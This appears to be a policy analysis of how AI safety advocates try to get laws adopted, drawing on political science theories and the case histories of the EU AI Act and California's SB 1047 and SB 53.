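# How Advocates Try to Get AI Safety Policies Adopted

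## How a policy gets adopted and what advocates can influence

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI through public policy. These risks include large attacks that AI makes easier to carry out and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Advocates draft proposals, brief legislators, run public campaigns and sometimes spend money on elections. They often work alongside outside organisations, which are groups that join AI policy campaigns but were founded for other purposes, such as child safety, labour, consumer protection or religion.

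Like other interest groups, AI safety advocates must choose which policy to push, when to push it, how to present it and whom to ally with. Political scientists have studied such choices for decades, mostly in health, energy and the environment, but researchers on AI risk took them up late. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) pointed out that the literature on AI risk contained a lot about what governments should do but very little about how they come to do it. They closed with a long list of questions, four of which concern adoption: which policies for reducing AI risk are most likely to be approved, which strategies improve a preferred policy's chances, who should join the coalition behind it and with what drawbacks, and how organisations outside the field can help.

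Perry and Uuk posed these questions without answering them. They meant the essay as a conversation starter, and they tested none of its ideas on an actual AI law. What they did supply was a tour of the political science that bears on an answer. (The policy likeliest to pass is also not always the one worth pushing, since some laws pass easily because they do little.)

### The stages, and one bill's path through Congress

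The simplest account of policymaking divides it into stages: agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. The agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously considering. According to Perry and Uuk, a problem gets onto the agenda when some part of the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people accept that government should. In formulation, officials, experts and interest groups work out proposals. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who decide. Adoption is the formal choice. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution, counts adoption as successful when one of several competing ideas becomes public policy.

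Advocates can first influence a policy through framing, which means choosing which aspect of a problem to stress, and so which solutions seem to fit it. Perry and Uuk give the example of disabled people who cannot use public transport. If this is a transport problem, a city can buy special vans, but if it is a civil rights problem, the city has to rebuild its buses and subways so that everyone has equal access. Advocates can likewise present a rule on testing AI models as consumer protection, national security or catastrophe prevention, and each framing will attract different allies and interest different committees.

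Adoption is harder to influence, especially in the United States, because there are many veto points, which are stages where a person or body, such as a governor, a committee or a chamber, can stop a measure. The teaching slides *The Legislative Process* (2021) list the basic steps for a bill: drafting, introduction, referral to a committee, hearings, amendment, a vote to send it to the floor, floor debate and a vote, the same process in the other chamber, and signature or veto by the executive. The process in Congress is more complicated than this outline.

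A hypothetical bill, the Model Testing Act, would require developers to submit each new frontier model to outside testers before release. It would also let an office in the Department of Commerce delay the release of a model that failed.

A member of the House of Representatives introduces the bill, and the Speaker refers it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The chair of the committee, or of the subcommittee that takes it up first, can stop the bill by doing nothing. In this example, both chairs let it proceed. The subcommittee holds a hearing, and the full committee approves the bill by a narrow vote after adding an exemption for small developers. The leaders of the majority party then decide whether the bill gets time on the House floor, and the Rules Committee, which they control, sets the terms of debate, including which amendments members may offer. Members can use a petition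 to force a vote against the leadership's wishes, but this takes 218 signatures, so some of the majority's own members must usually defy their leaders. A simple majority on the floor is enough to pass the bill.

The bill starts again in the Senate, this time in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the committee approves it, the majority leader decides whether to call it up. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, so a single objecting senator can force it to spend days of floor time on a bill, which is often enough to stop a minor one. Opponents can also filibuster by refusing to let debate end, and supporters then normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end it. The Model Testing Act has 54. Its sponsors win over the other six by giving up the power to delay a release and keeping only the tests and a duty to publish the results.

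When the two chambers pass different bills, negotiators from both settle on one text and each chamber votes again, because only an identical text can go to the president. The president may veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. All of this has to happen within a two-year Congress, or the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again. Sponsors with little time sometimes attach their text to a bill that Congress can hardly avoid passing, such as the annual defence bill, which gets it past several of these steps at once.

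A policy must get through every veto point, so opponents can stop it by winning at just one. Advocates have the same advantage when they try to block a policy. Perry and Uuk add that a long series of veto points gives several coalitions a chance to influence the law, so even a dominant one cannot simply dictate it.

The stages are useful for describing what happens, but they don't explain why the subcommittee chair decided to hold a hearing or why the six senators changed their minds. Sabatier (1991) argued in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* that the model had outlived its usefulness, largely because it is "not a causal theory". Policies also don't always go through the stages in order. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Assessing the Stages Model* cites gun control measures that reached the adoption stage and then went back to agenda setting. Perry and Uuk, who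 built their essay on the model, acknowledged the criticism.

The policy cycle model still has some uses. *Policy Cycle Still Spinning While World Turning*, a call for papers from the International Political Science Association, credits it with dividing a very complex process into parts so that researchers can apply a causal theory to each. Wyatt, in *Policy Cycle Models*, defends it as practical guidance for people who manage policy. For advocates, it is mostly useful for working out who decides next. A subcommittee chair planning a hearing needs witnesses and a draft text, which do little to secure a sixtieth vote in the Senate.

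### Three streams and a short window

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon sought to explain why some proposals get a hearing and others wait for years. He described three streams that run through government largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists inside and outside government develop, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of leadership, pressure from interest groups and the public mood.

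A policy window is a short period in which public attention, a workable proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a measure can advance. Usually someone has to join the proposal to a problem and get it adopted, spending time, money or reputation to do so. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon's theory is about ambiguity, meaning that there is more than one way to think about the same problem. More information does not remove this ambiguity. In an example Perry and Uuk borrow from Zahariadis, research can show how AIDS spreads, but it cannot settle whether AIDS is a health, educational, political or moral issue. This is why framing has so much influence, and why policy entrepreneurs can affect the outcome.

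The draft Model Testing Act might have sat with a think tank for two years when criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network. A few weeks later, a new chair who wants to make a name in technology policy takes over the subcommittee. If an advocate brings the draft to the chair that month, the chair may consider it seriously, whereas a year earlier it would have got only a polite reply.

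The attack on the hospitals is a focusing event, a sudden event that draws wide attention to a problem. Perry and Uuk's example from AI is the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Thomas Birkland, whose research Signé summarises, found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, so advocates may need to do more than wait for a disaster. Much depends on whether the public already takes an interest in the field, whether the event's causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act on it. An AI accident with a disputed cause could well lead to no new law.

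Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them because attention moves to another problem. They conclude that advocates may need to have a solution ready before the attention arrives. Bill Clinton, for instance, made health reform a priority of his 1992 presidential campaign, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass its bill.

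In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed splitting Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether the proposal becomes law. Party seat counts and veto powers matter most in the decision window. So a burst of public concern might get the Model Testing Act a hearing, but the bill could still fall six votes short in the Senate.

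Legislators also respond to some kinds of public attention more than others. A 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, as reported by Signé, found that attention to AI on social media shaped Congress's agenda overall, but that the effect held only when people discussed AI's economic side. Policymakers did not follow public discussion of AI's ethical implications, although their own attention to ethics was growing. Advocates therefore cannot assume that widespread discussion of AI will lead Congress to take up the issues they care about.

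Besides framing, policy entrepreneurs can take an issue to a friendlier forum, for example from Congress to a state legislature, which political scientists call venue shopping. They can also divide a large reform into small steps, each of which looks safe to approve. Some tactics have drawbacks. Perry and Uuk recall that campaigners against autonomous weapons got little coverage when they warned of "armed quadcopters", but a great deal after they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film. Perry and Uuk wondered how this would affect the field in the long run, but did not offer an answer.

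DeLeo and colleagues concede that researchers have used the terms of Kingdon's theory loosely, often defining them differently, and Sabatier complained early on that it needed more analysis of the conditions that create windows. A window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than before. The theory therefore gives advocates good reason to prepare for a window, but little help in predicting when one will open.

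### Coalitions and what they can bargain over

The years between windows also matter, and Kingdon says less about who works with whom during that time. Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework, at first with Hank Jenkins-Smith, to explain change over a decade or more. An advocacy coalition is a set of groups and officials who share policy beliefs and coordinate over years. Its members can include legislators, agency staff, researchers, journalists and even judges. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) estimate that a policy field generally has two to five coalitions.

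Beliefs hold a coalition together, and the framework sorts them into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, for instance about liberty and equality or government and markets. People acquire them mostly in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole policy field, including how serious its problems are, what causes them and how much authority government should have over them. These are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs are narrower and cover matters such as a programme's detailed rules, its budget or the state of a problem in one locality.

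A senator who distrusts regulation of any kind is expressing a deep core belief. The same senator's opinion that frontier models pose no grave danger belongs to the policy core. Whether testers should have 30 days or 90, and who should pay them, are secondary questions, and the two sides can bargain most easily over these. Sabatier and Weible explain that changing a narrow belief takes less evidence and requires fewer people to agree. In their example, people are more willing to revise their view of what causes air pollution in Los Angeles than their view of what causes it nationwide. A concession on a detail also leaves everyone's larger convictions intact. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, some people want to develop the land and others want to preserve it, but both camps might accept limits on building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

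This helps to explain why the sponsors of the Model Testing Act had to give up the power to delay a release to win the last six votes. That power raises the question of how much authority government should have over AI companies, which is a policy core matter. The sponsors could have bargained over the number of days, but not over the principle.

Bargaining is harder still because of what Sabatier calls the devil shift. People remember defeats better than victories, and they come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. This draws allies closer together and makes them less willing to talk to the other side. Political institutions can counteract this. In the United States, a major reform needs more than a bare majority to get past all the veto points, so coalitions have a reason to be inclusive and seek compromise. That incentive is weaker in Britain,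 where decisions are far more centralised.

Advocates deciding whom to recruit can use the framework's list of the resources that coalitions use: legal authority, public support, information, people who will turn out for a campaign, money and skilled leadership. An outside organisation is presumably most useful to AI safety advocates when it has something they lack, such as a trade union's members in every congressional district. Because the field was young, parts of AI policy did not yet have settled coalitions, and Perry and Uuk saw a chance for advocates to shape them.

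Such alliances have limits. In California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed marine protected areas, but they disagreed about the causes of the problem, and Weible and Sabatier found that the coalition had split into two groups that coordinated separately. Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework had not shown that people with shared beliefs actually work together. In a later survey on the Californian dispute, Weible found that they generally did, but Daniel Nohrstedt found in another study that political actors gave up some policy core beliefs in exchange for party unity and votes. Advocates would be unwise to assume that legislators act only on their stated convictions.

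### How the type of policy shapes the fight

Theodore Lowi's *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972) is relevant to Perry and Uuk's question about which policies are most likely to win approval. Lowi began from the assumption that "policies determine politics", whereas most political scientists treated policy as the product of politics. He reasoned that governments coerce in different ways. The threat of a penalty can be immediate or remote, and it can apply to particular people's conduct or work through the conditions in which everyone acts. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of policy.

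| Type | What it does | Lowi's examples | An example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Pays for benefits to particular groups out of general funds | Nineteenth-century land policies, subsidies | Grants for AI safety research |
| Regulatory | Restricts or requires certain conduct | Rules against substandard goods and fraudulent advertising | AI safety standards |
| Redistributive | Shifts wealth between broad classes of people | Progressive income tax, social security | A basic income for a time when AI displaces workers |
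| Constituent | Changes the structure or rules of government | Redrawing electoral districts, a new agency | A new office for AI |

Lowi found support in American history. For most of the nineteenth century, the federal government produced mainly distributive policies, and Congress worked through party deals and vote trading while presidents remained passive. President Grover Cleveland was passive too, with the important exception of the fight to repeal the Silver Purchase Act. Lowi argued that the issue itself was exceptional.

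Perry and Uuk applied the idea to two policies meant to reduce the dangers of AI. A basic income would move large sums between classes, so they expected a national controversy between those who would gain and those who would lose. Safety standards would restrict a few companies, and the public rarely pays much attention to regulation, so they expected that fight to stay largely among regulators, experts and business.

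That expectation has not held for AI in 2026. By the autumn, a surge of public alarm had reached Congress, and political groups were spending money on midterm candidates because of AI policy.

Part of the trouble may lie in the typology. Sabatier reported in 1991 that critics found it unclear how a type of policy produces a type of politics, and had difficulty assigning particular decisions to a type. Heinelt's *Policies Determine Politics* discusses similar doubts about how much the thesis explains in single fields such as pensions or migration. Sabatier thought the typology could probably be repaired if scholars looked at who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits, and accepted that one law can contain several types. Dean Mann had found several types in the Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1972, whose different parts produced different kinds of politics.

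The repaired version is also more useful to an advocate because a sponsor can change a bill's mix of policy types. The testing rule in the Model Testing Act is regulatory, and the office in the Department of Commerce is a constituent measure. Adding research grants for universities would give the bill a distributive part, and an undecided senator could then point to money for their home state. If the sponsors instead used a new tax on AI companies to pay every household a dividend, the bill would be redistributive and would attract many more supporters and opponents.

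## The EU AI Act: adding general-purpose models to a law already being written

Advocates can also change a bill that other people have written. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. It had no rules for general-purpose AI systems, such as the language model GPT-3, which can do many tasks and so have no single intended purpose. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 had a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable.

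Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, so amending the existing bill was easier than persuading the Commission to start again with a separate one on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, each write their own version of a Commission proposal. The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts the Council's version. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle on a common version in closed meetings called trilogues. Advocates who convince one presidency or a few members of the Parliament (MEPs) can get their text into a bill that governments already want to pass, but they must accept a structure and timetable that others have chosen.

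### From exclusion to inclusion

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) less than four months after the proposal. The Council's first move went against the institute's position. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, added an Article 52a clarifying that the law did not cover general-purpose systems unless someone used them in a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which putting such a system on the market would not in itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act.

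This was a setback, but it also gave advocates an article to amend. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March, listed general-purpose systems first. In May the institute drafted a definition and three replacement articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The articles would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and meet the Act's high-risk requirements as far as possible. An independent body would have reviewed their documentation and quality management before release.

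The institute presented this largely as a matter of fairness to European business. It borrowed an argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, and warned that small companies would otherwise have to make American models comply with the law and might be unable to. Its examples of harm were biased output, extremist content and leaked personal data, and did not include catastrophes.

On 13 May 2022 France, which held the presidency next, reversed the Slovenian position. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new text covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their developers some of the duties. The French drafters said the change shared responsibility fairly along the supply chain.

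Advocates found allies outside AI safety early. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute complained that the Council's text still failed to address the harms of general-purpose AI systems. That October, the institute published a letter from ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now. The groups wanted developers and users to share responsibility according to their control and resources (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

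Companies also lobbied. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo later made public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today, 2023). Microsoft and Google likewise wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied AI to a high-risk use. In a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments.

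OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council unanimously adopted its position, which covered general-purpose systems but let the Commission decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to them.

### The lobbying of 2023

The Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT sped this up. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs leading the work, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. In April the AI Now Institute and other researchers published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act.

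The position the Parliament adopted in June was narrower. Its Article 28b set duties for developers of foundation models, Stanford University's term for models that people can adapt to many tasks. The developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, but their models would not automatically count as high-risk.

*Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this narrowing to pressure from large technology companies. The group counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. In the Parliament, industry accounted for 185 of 277 meetings. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, and Microsoft asked negotiators to remove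 references to independent experts. The counts are good evidence of unequal access, but not of which meetings changed the text.

In *AI Act Trilogue* (2023), Mark Brakel and Uuk set out what the Future of Life Institute wanted from the final negotiations. They again asked for third-party assessment, and now also for a new EU agency and "know-your-customer" checks, which would make developers monitor how business customers used their systems. They urged negotiators to write the rules into the Act instead of leaving them to the Commission.

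The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, focused on how to decide which models needed the most scrutiny. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, which it published on 27 September 2023, proposed three tiers. About ten providers of cutting-edge models would face every requirement, while more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would face only a few. Regulators could sort models by compute, the amount of calculation used in training, until better measures existed. Developers know this amount in advance because compute is a major cost.

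### The last ten weeks

Three weeks later the Spanish presidency sent governments a note with a similar idea. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 17 October, outlined basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, identified partly by compute. Testers vetted by a new AI Office would attack these models to find weaknesses, and independent auditors would check compliance. Google (2023) opposed using compute and wanted any extra tier to depend on tests of what models could do, with voluntary codes settling the details.

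In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on the models themselves, although France's own presidency had brought general-purpose systems into the law. Agence Europe reported that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", with developers publishing technical information about their models under a code of conduct. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, had argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the three governments' opposition could endanger the whole Act.

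Cost was one of the main objections. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the Parliament's rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model, assuming San Francisco salaries, five employees working for three months and a failed first external evaluation. The Future Society was campaigning for such rules, but it published its assumptions, so opponents could have disputed particular figures. European businesses were divided. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, supported requirements on foundation models.

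The next draft moved toward the three governments' position. The presidency's note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), kept two tiers but dropped the vetted testers and independent auditors. It contained, in its own words, "only very limited obligations". A model would enter the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that make up compute, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

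About a week later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25. Most outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25, above the new threshold but below the old one. The proposal also made adversarial testing compulsory for the upper tier, though developers could do it themselves. Open-source models below that tier were exempt from most of the duties. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

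France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population and could have blocked the Act with one more government. They probably held back because they had won real concessions and because nobody wanted to reopen the bill after the European elections of June 2024. The dispute had also shifted from whether government should regulate models at all to the size of a threshold and the use of codes, which were easier to settle.

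### What advocates asked for and what they got

| Request | Made by | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Future of Life Institute | Yes, with exemptions for many open-source models |
| Third-party assessment before release | Future of Life Institute, Brakel and Uuk | No, developers evaluate their own models |
| Know-your-customer checks | Brakel and Uuk | No |
| A new EU agency | Brakel and Uuk | An AI Office inside the Commission |
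| Rules in the law, not in later acts | Brakel and Uuk | General duties in the law, details in codes and standards |
| Tiers based on compute | The Future Society | Two tiers, with a threshold of 10^25 |
| An upper tier based on impact on society | Stanford CRFM | Compute by default, though the Commission can also consider a model's reach |

The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), Stanford CRFM noted that the law kept much of what CRFM had proposed but gave outside researchers no access to models. Advocates got much of what they wanted on which models the law covers, but little on who checks them.

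The main objection to the tactic is that the AI Act was poorly suited to general-purpose models. It was designed as a product safety law for systems with a known purpose, and the late additions nearly defeated rules on hiring, policing and credit that other groups had spent years on. But including the rules on models in the Act gave them protection that a separate bill would have lacked, because governments that disliked them would have had to reject a law they otherwise supported.

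### Advocates or ChatGPT?

The French draft came six months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain how general-purpose AI entered the bill. It is a much better explanation for the events of 2023, when the Parliament wrote duties for developers directly into its text and heads of government began arguing about the subject. This sequence fits Cairney and Zahariadis's advice to have a solution ready before an issue gets attention.

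But an early date doesn't show that advocates were responsible. Slovenia had already raised the question, several governments had commented on its article, and committees in the Parliament were drafting their own amendments. The Future of Life Institute's definition of general-purpose AI was also nearly identical to Slovenia's, so the resemblance between the institute's text and later drafts is weak evidence that the institute influenced them.

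The compute threshold is a better candidate, since The Future Society published its plan shortly before the Council's October note, but the threshold could also have come from other sources. The presidency credited "very recent research", and the 10^26 figure in its November draft matched one in a US executive order of 30 October. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the final rules to the Parliament's and Council's positions and to earlier EU laws on digital services and markets. The October note supports this, because its vetted testers were modelled on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

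The evidence is clearer that ideas from AI safety reached the drafters. The December draft's list of possible systemic risks includes control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Public excitement about a chatbot would more likely have led to rules on copyright and labelling AI-generated content, which negotiators also added. But the drafters attributed the list to "international approaches", so it may have come through the AI Safety Summit that Britain had held a month earlier rather than from lobbying in Brussels.

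Internal papers could settle some of these questions. Dated French drafts from early 2022 would show whether officials had decided to cover general-purpose AI before they heard from advocates. If the Parliament's working drafts from the autumn of 2022 already contained duties like those in Article 28b, ChatGPT mattered less than most accounts suggest. The best evidence of advocates' influence in 2023 would be a distinctive phrase or number that appeared first in an advocate's submission and then in an official draft, along with interviews in which officials explained where they got it. Claims about corporate influence need the same kind of evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained company submissions from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests, and a researcher could try to get advocates' submissions the same way.

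On present evidence, advocates helped keep general-purpose models in the bill when few people were paying attention, and probably helped supply the method for choosing which models to regulate. Nobody has shown that the Act would have lacked these rules without them.

### The fight after adoption

The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests they must run or how much risk is acceptable. A Code of Practice was to fill these gaps until the EU had formal technical standards. Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply.

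Google had wanted codes to settle such details, and Brakel and Uuk had warned against deferring the rules. After the deal, both sides had reason to lobby over the Code. Independent experts led the drafting, which had about 1,000 participants. One of the chairs was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 had publicly opposed exempting foundation models. The Future Society sent recommendations on the third draft. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners accused large companies of weakening the text. They found that these companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Industry also asked for more time to comply and for a higher compute threshold.

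The Code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The European Commission lists that chapter as relevant only to models with systemic risk. Advocates recovered part of what they had lost in November 2023, but only for companies that sign. Meta refused to sign the Code, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Laws in California and New York have since imposed some similar duties.

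The threshold can also change, because the Act lets the Commission amend it without a new law. The Commission describes the figure of 10^25 as "currently under review". The think tank CERRE (2025) argued that compute could quickly become a poor proxy for risk as techniques change, much as Google had in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, considered the threshold imperfect but the best method available. It was more worried that weak enforcement and unclear rules would make the Act a "paper tiger".

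In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act through a bill known as the digital omnibus. The bill would postpone the rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, but not the duties for general-purpose models. It would also give the AI Office more authority over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded that in April 2026 governments were still negotiating how to divide that authority between the AI Office and national regulators. Advocates who had helped get general-purpose models into the Act now had to follow a second bill to see who would supervise the products built on those models.

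## California and New York: from a vetoed bill to narrower laws

Advocates in California helped write their own bill, whereas in Brussels they had amended one that governments already wanted to pass, so they had to decide how much to ask for. Senate Bill 1047 would have made AI companies responsible for catastrophes their models helped cause, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois then enacted similar laws.

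Advocates often have to choose between a strong proposal that may fail and a weaker one that will probably pass. California tried both within about a year, with the same governor and many of the same opponents. The comparison is the best evidence available on this choice in AI policy, though it is imperfect because AI and its politics also changed during that time.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

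The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down before they started training it, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations, even before any harm occurred if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

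The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener amended it heavily in August on the advice of industry. According to Bustamante, the changes removed the penalty of perjury and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for several of the changes. It then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi remained opposed.

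The Assembly approved the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then passed it by 30 to 9. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, observed in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that open-source academics and smaller companies largely kept up their opposition even after Wiener had made real concessions. The amendments had changed who would enforce the duty of care and how, but many opponents objected to the duty itself. In Sabatier's terms, Wiener was offering secondary concessions in a dispute about the policy core.

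Both sides cited polls. A survey for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce warned respondents to its survey of fines of tens of millions of dollars for start-ups, and found only 28% in favour of SB 1047 and 46% against. Results this far apart suggest that most people had no settled opinion about the bill and responded to the description they heard. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed Newsom for disregarding the public in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). But support for safety tests in a survey does not mean that voters would punish a governor for vetoing them.

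### The veto message and the experts

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He asked for rules based on evidence.

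Overriding the veto would have taken a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. Advocates therefore needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he seemed to have described one in his veto message.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 turned out to be a poor guide to what he would sign. He later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, leaves out small, specialised models and ignores where a system is used. If anything, SB 53 is narrower, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The most likely explanation is that the duties in SB 1047, and the companies fighting them, had mattered more than the threshold. Newsom may also have changed his mind about thresholds in the intervening year.

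On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading academics would help the state develop an alternative. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report supported more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting incidents. It endorsed no particular bill and avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement. According to Government Technology, the group hoped California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders."

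Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only the least controversial parts of the old bill, which were protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. After the report came out, he added duties that followed its recommendations. The final law's opening findings cite the group and its report. It would have been awkward for Newsom to veto a bill that put into law the advice he had asked for.

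Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and the advocacy group Secure AI Project joined them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer listed as a sponsor.

### What SB 53 dropped

The texts of the two bills, the later one reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, differ most on what happens when a model causes harm.

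| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the attorney general could seek damages | No duty to prevent harm; penalties only for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Developers and large computing clusters must be able to shut models down | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe how they use outside evaluators |
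| Safety framework | Must meet the duty of care; companies publish a redacted copy | Companies choose the content, publish it and must follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
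| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Dropping liability probably did the most to win over large developers and their investors. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided after a catastrophe whether a company had been careful enough, and no company could know in advance what it might owe. Adam Billen of Encode discussed the new approach, "transparency without liability", in TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*.

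The shutdown requirement had worried open-source developers in particular, because they cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. By August 2024 the requirement covered only models under the developer's own control, so dropping it eased these developers' fears more than it reduced their obligations. Large companies can presumably already turn off the models they run, but the requirement would have legally obliged them to keep that ability and to say in advance when they would use it.

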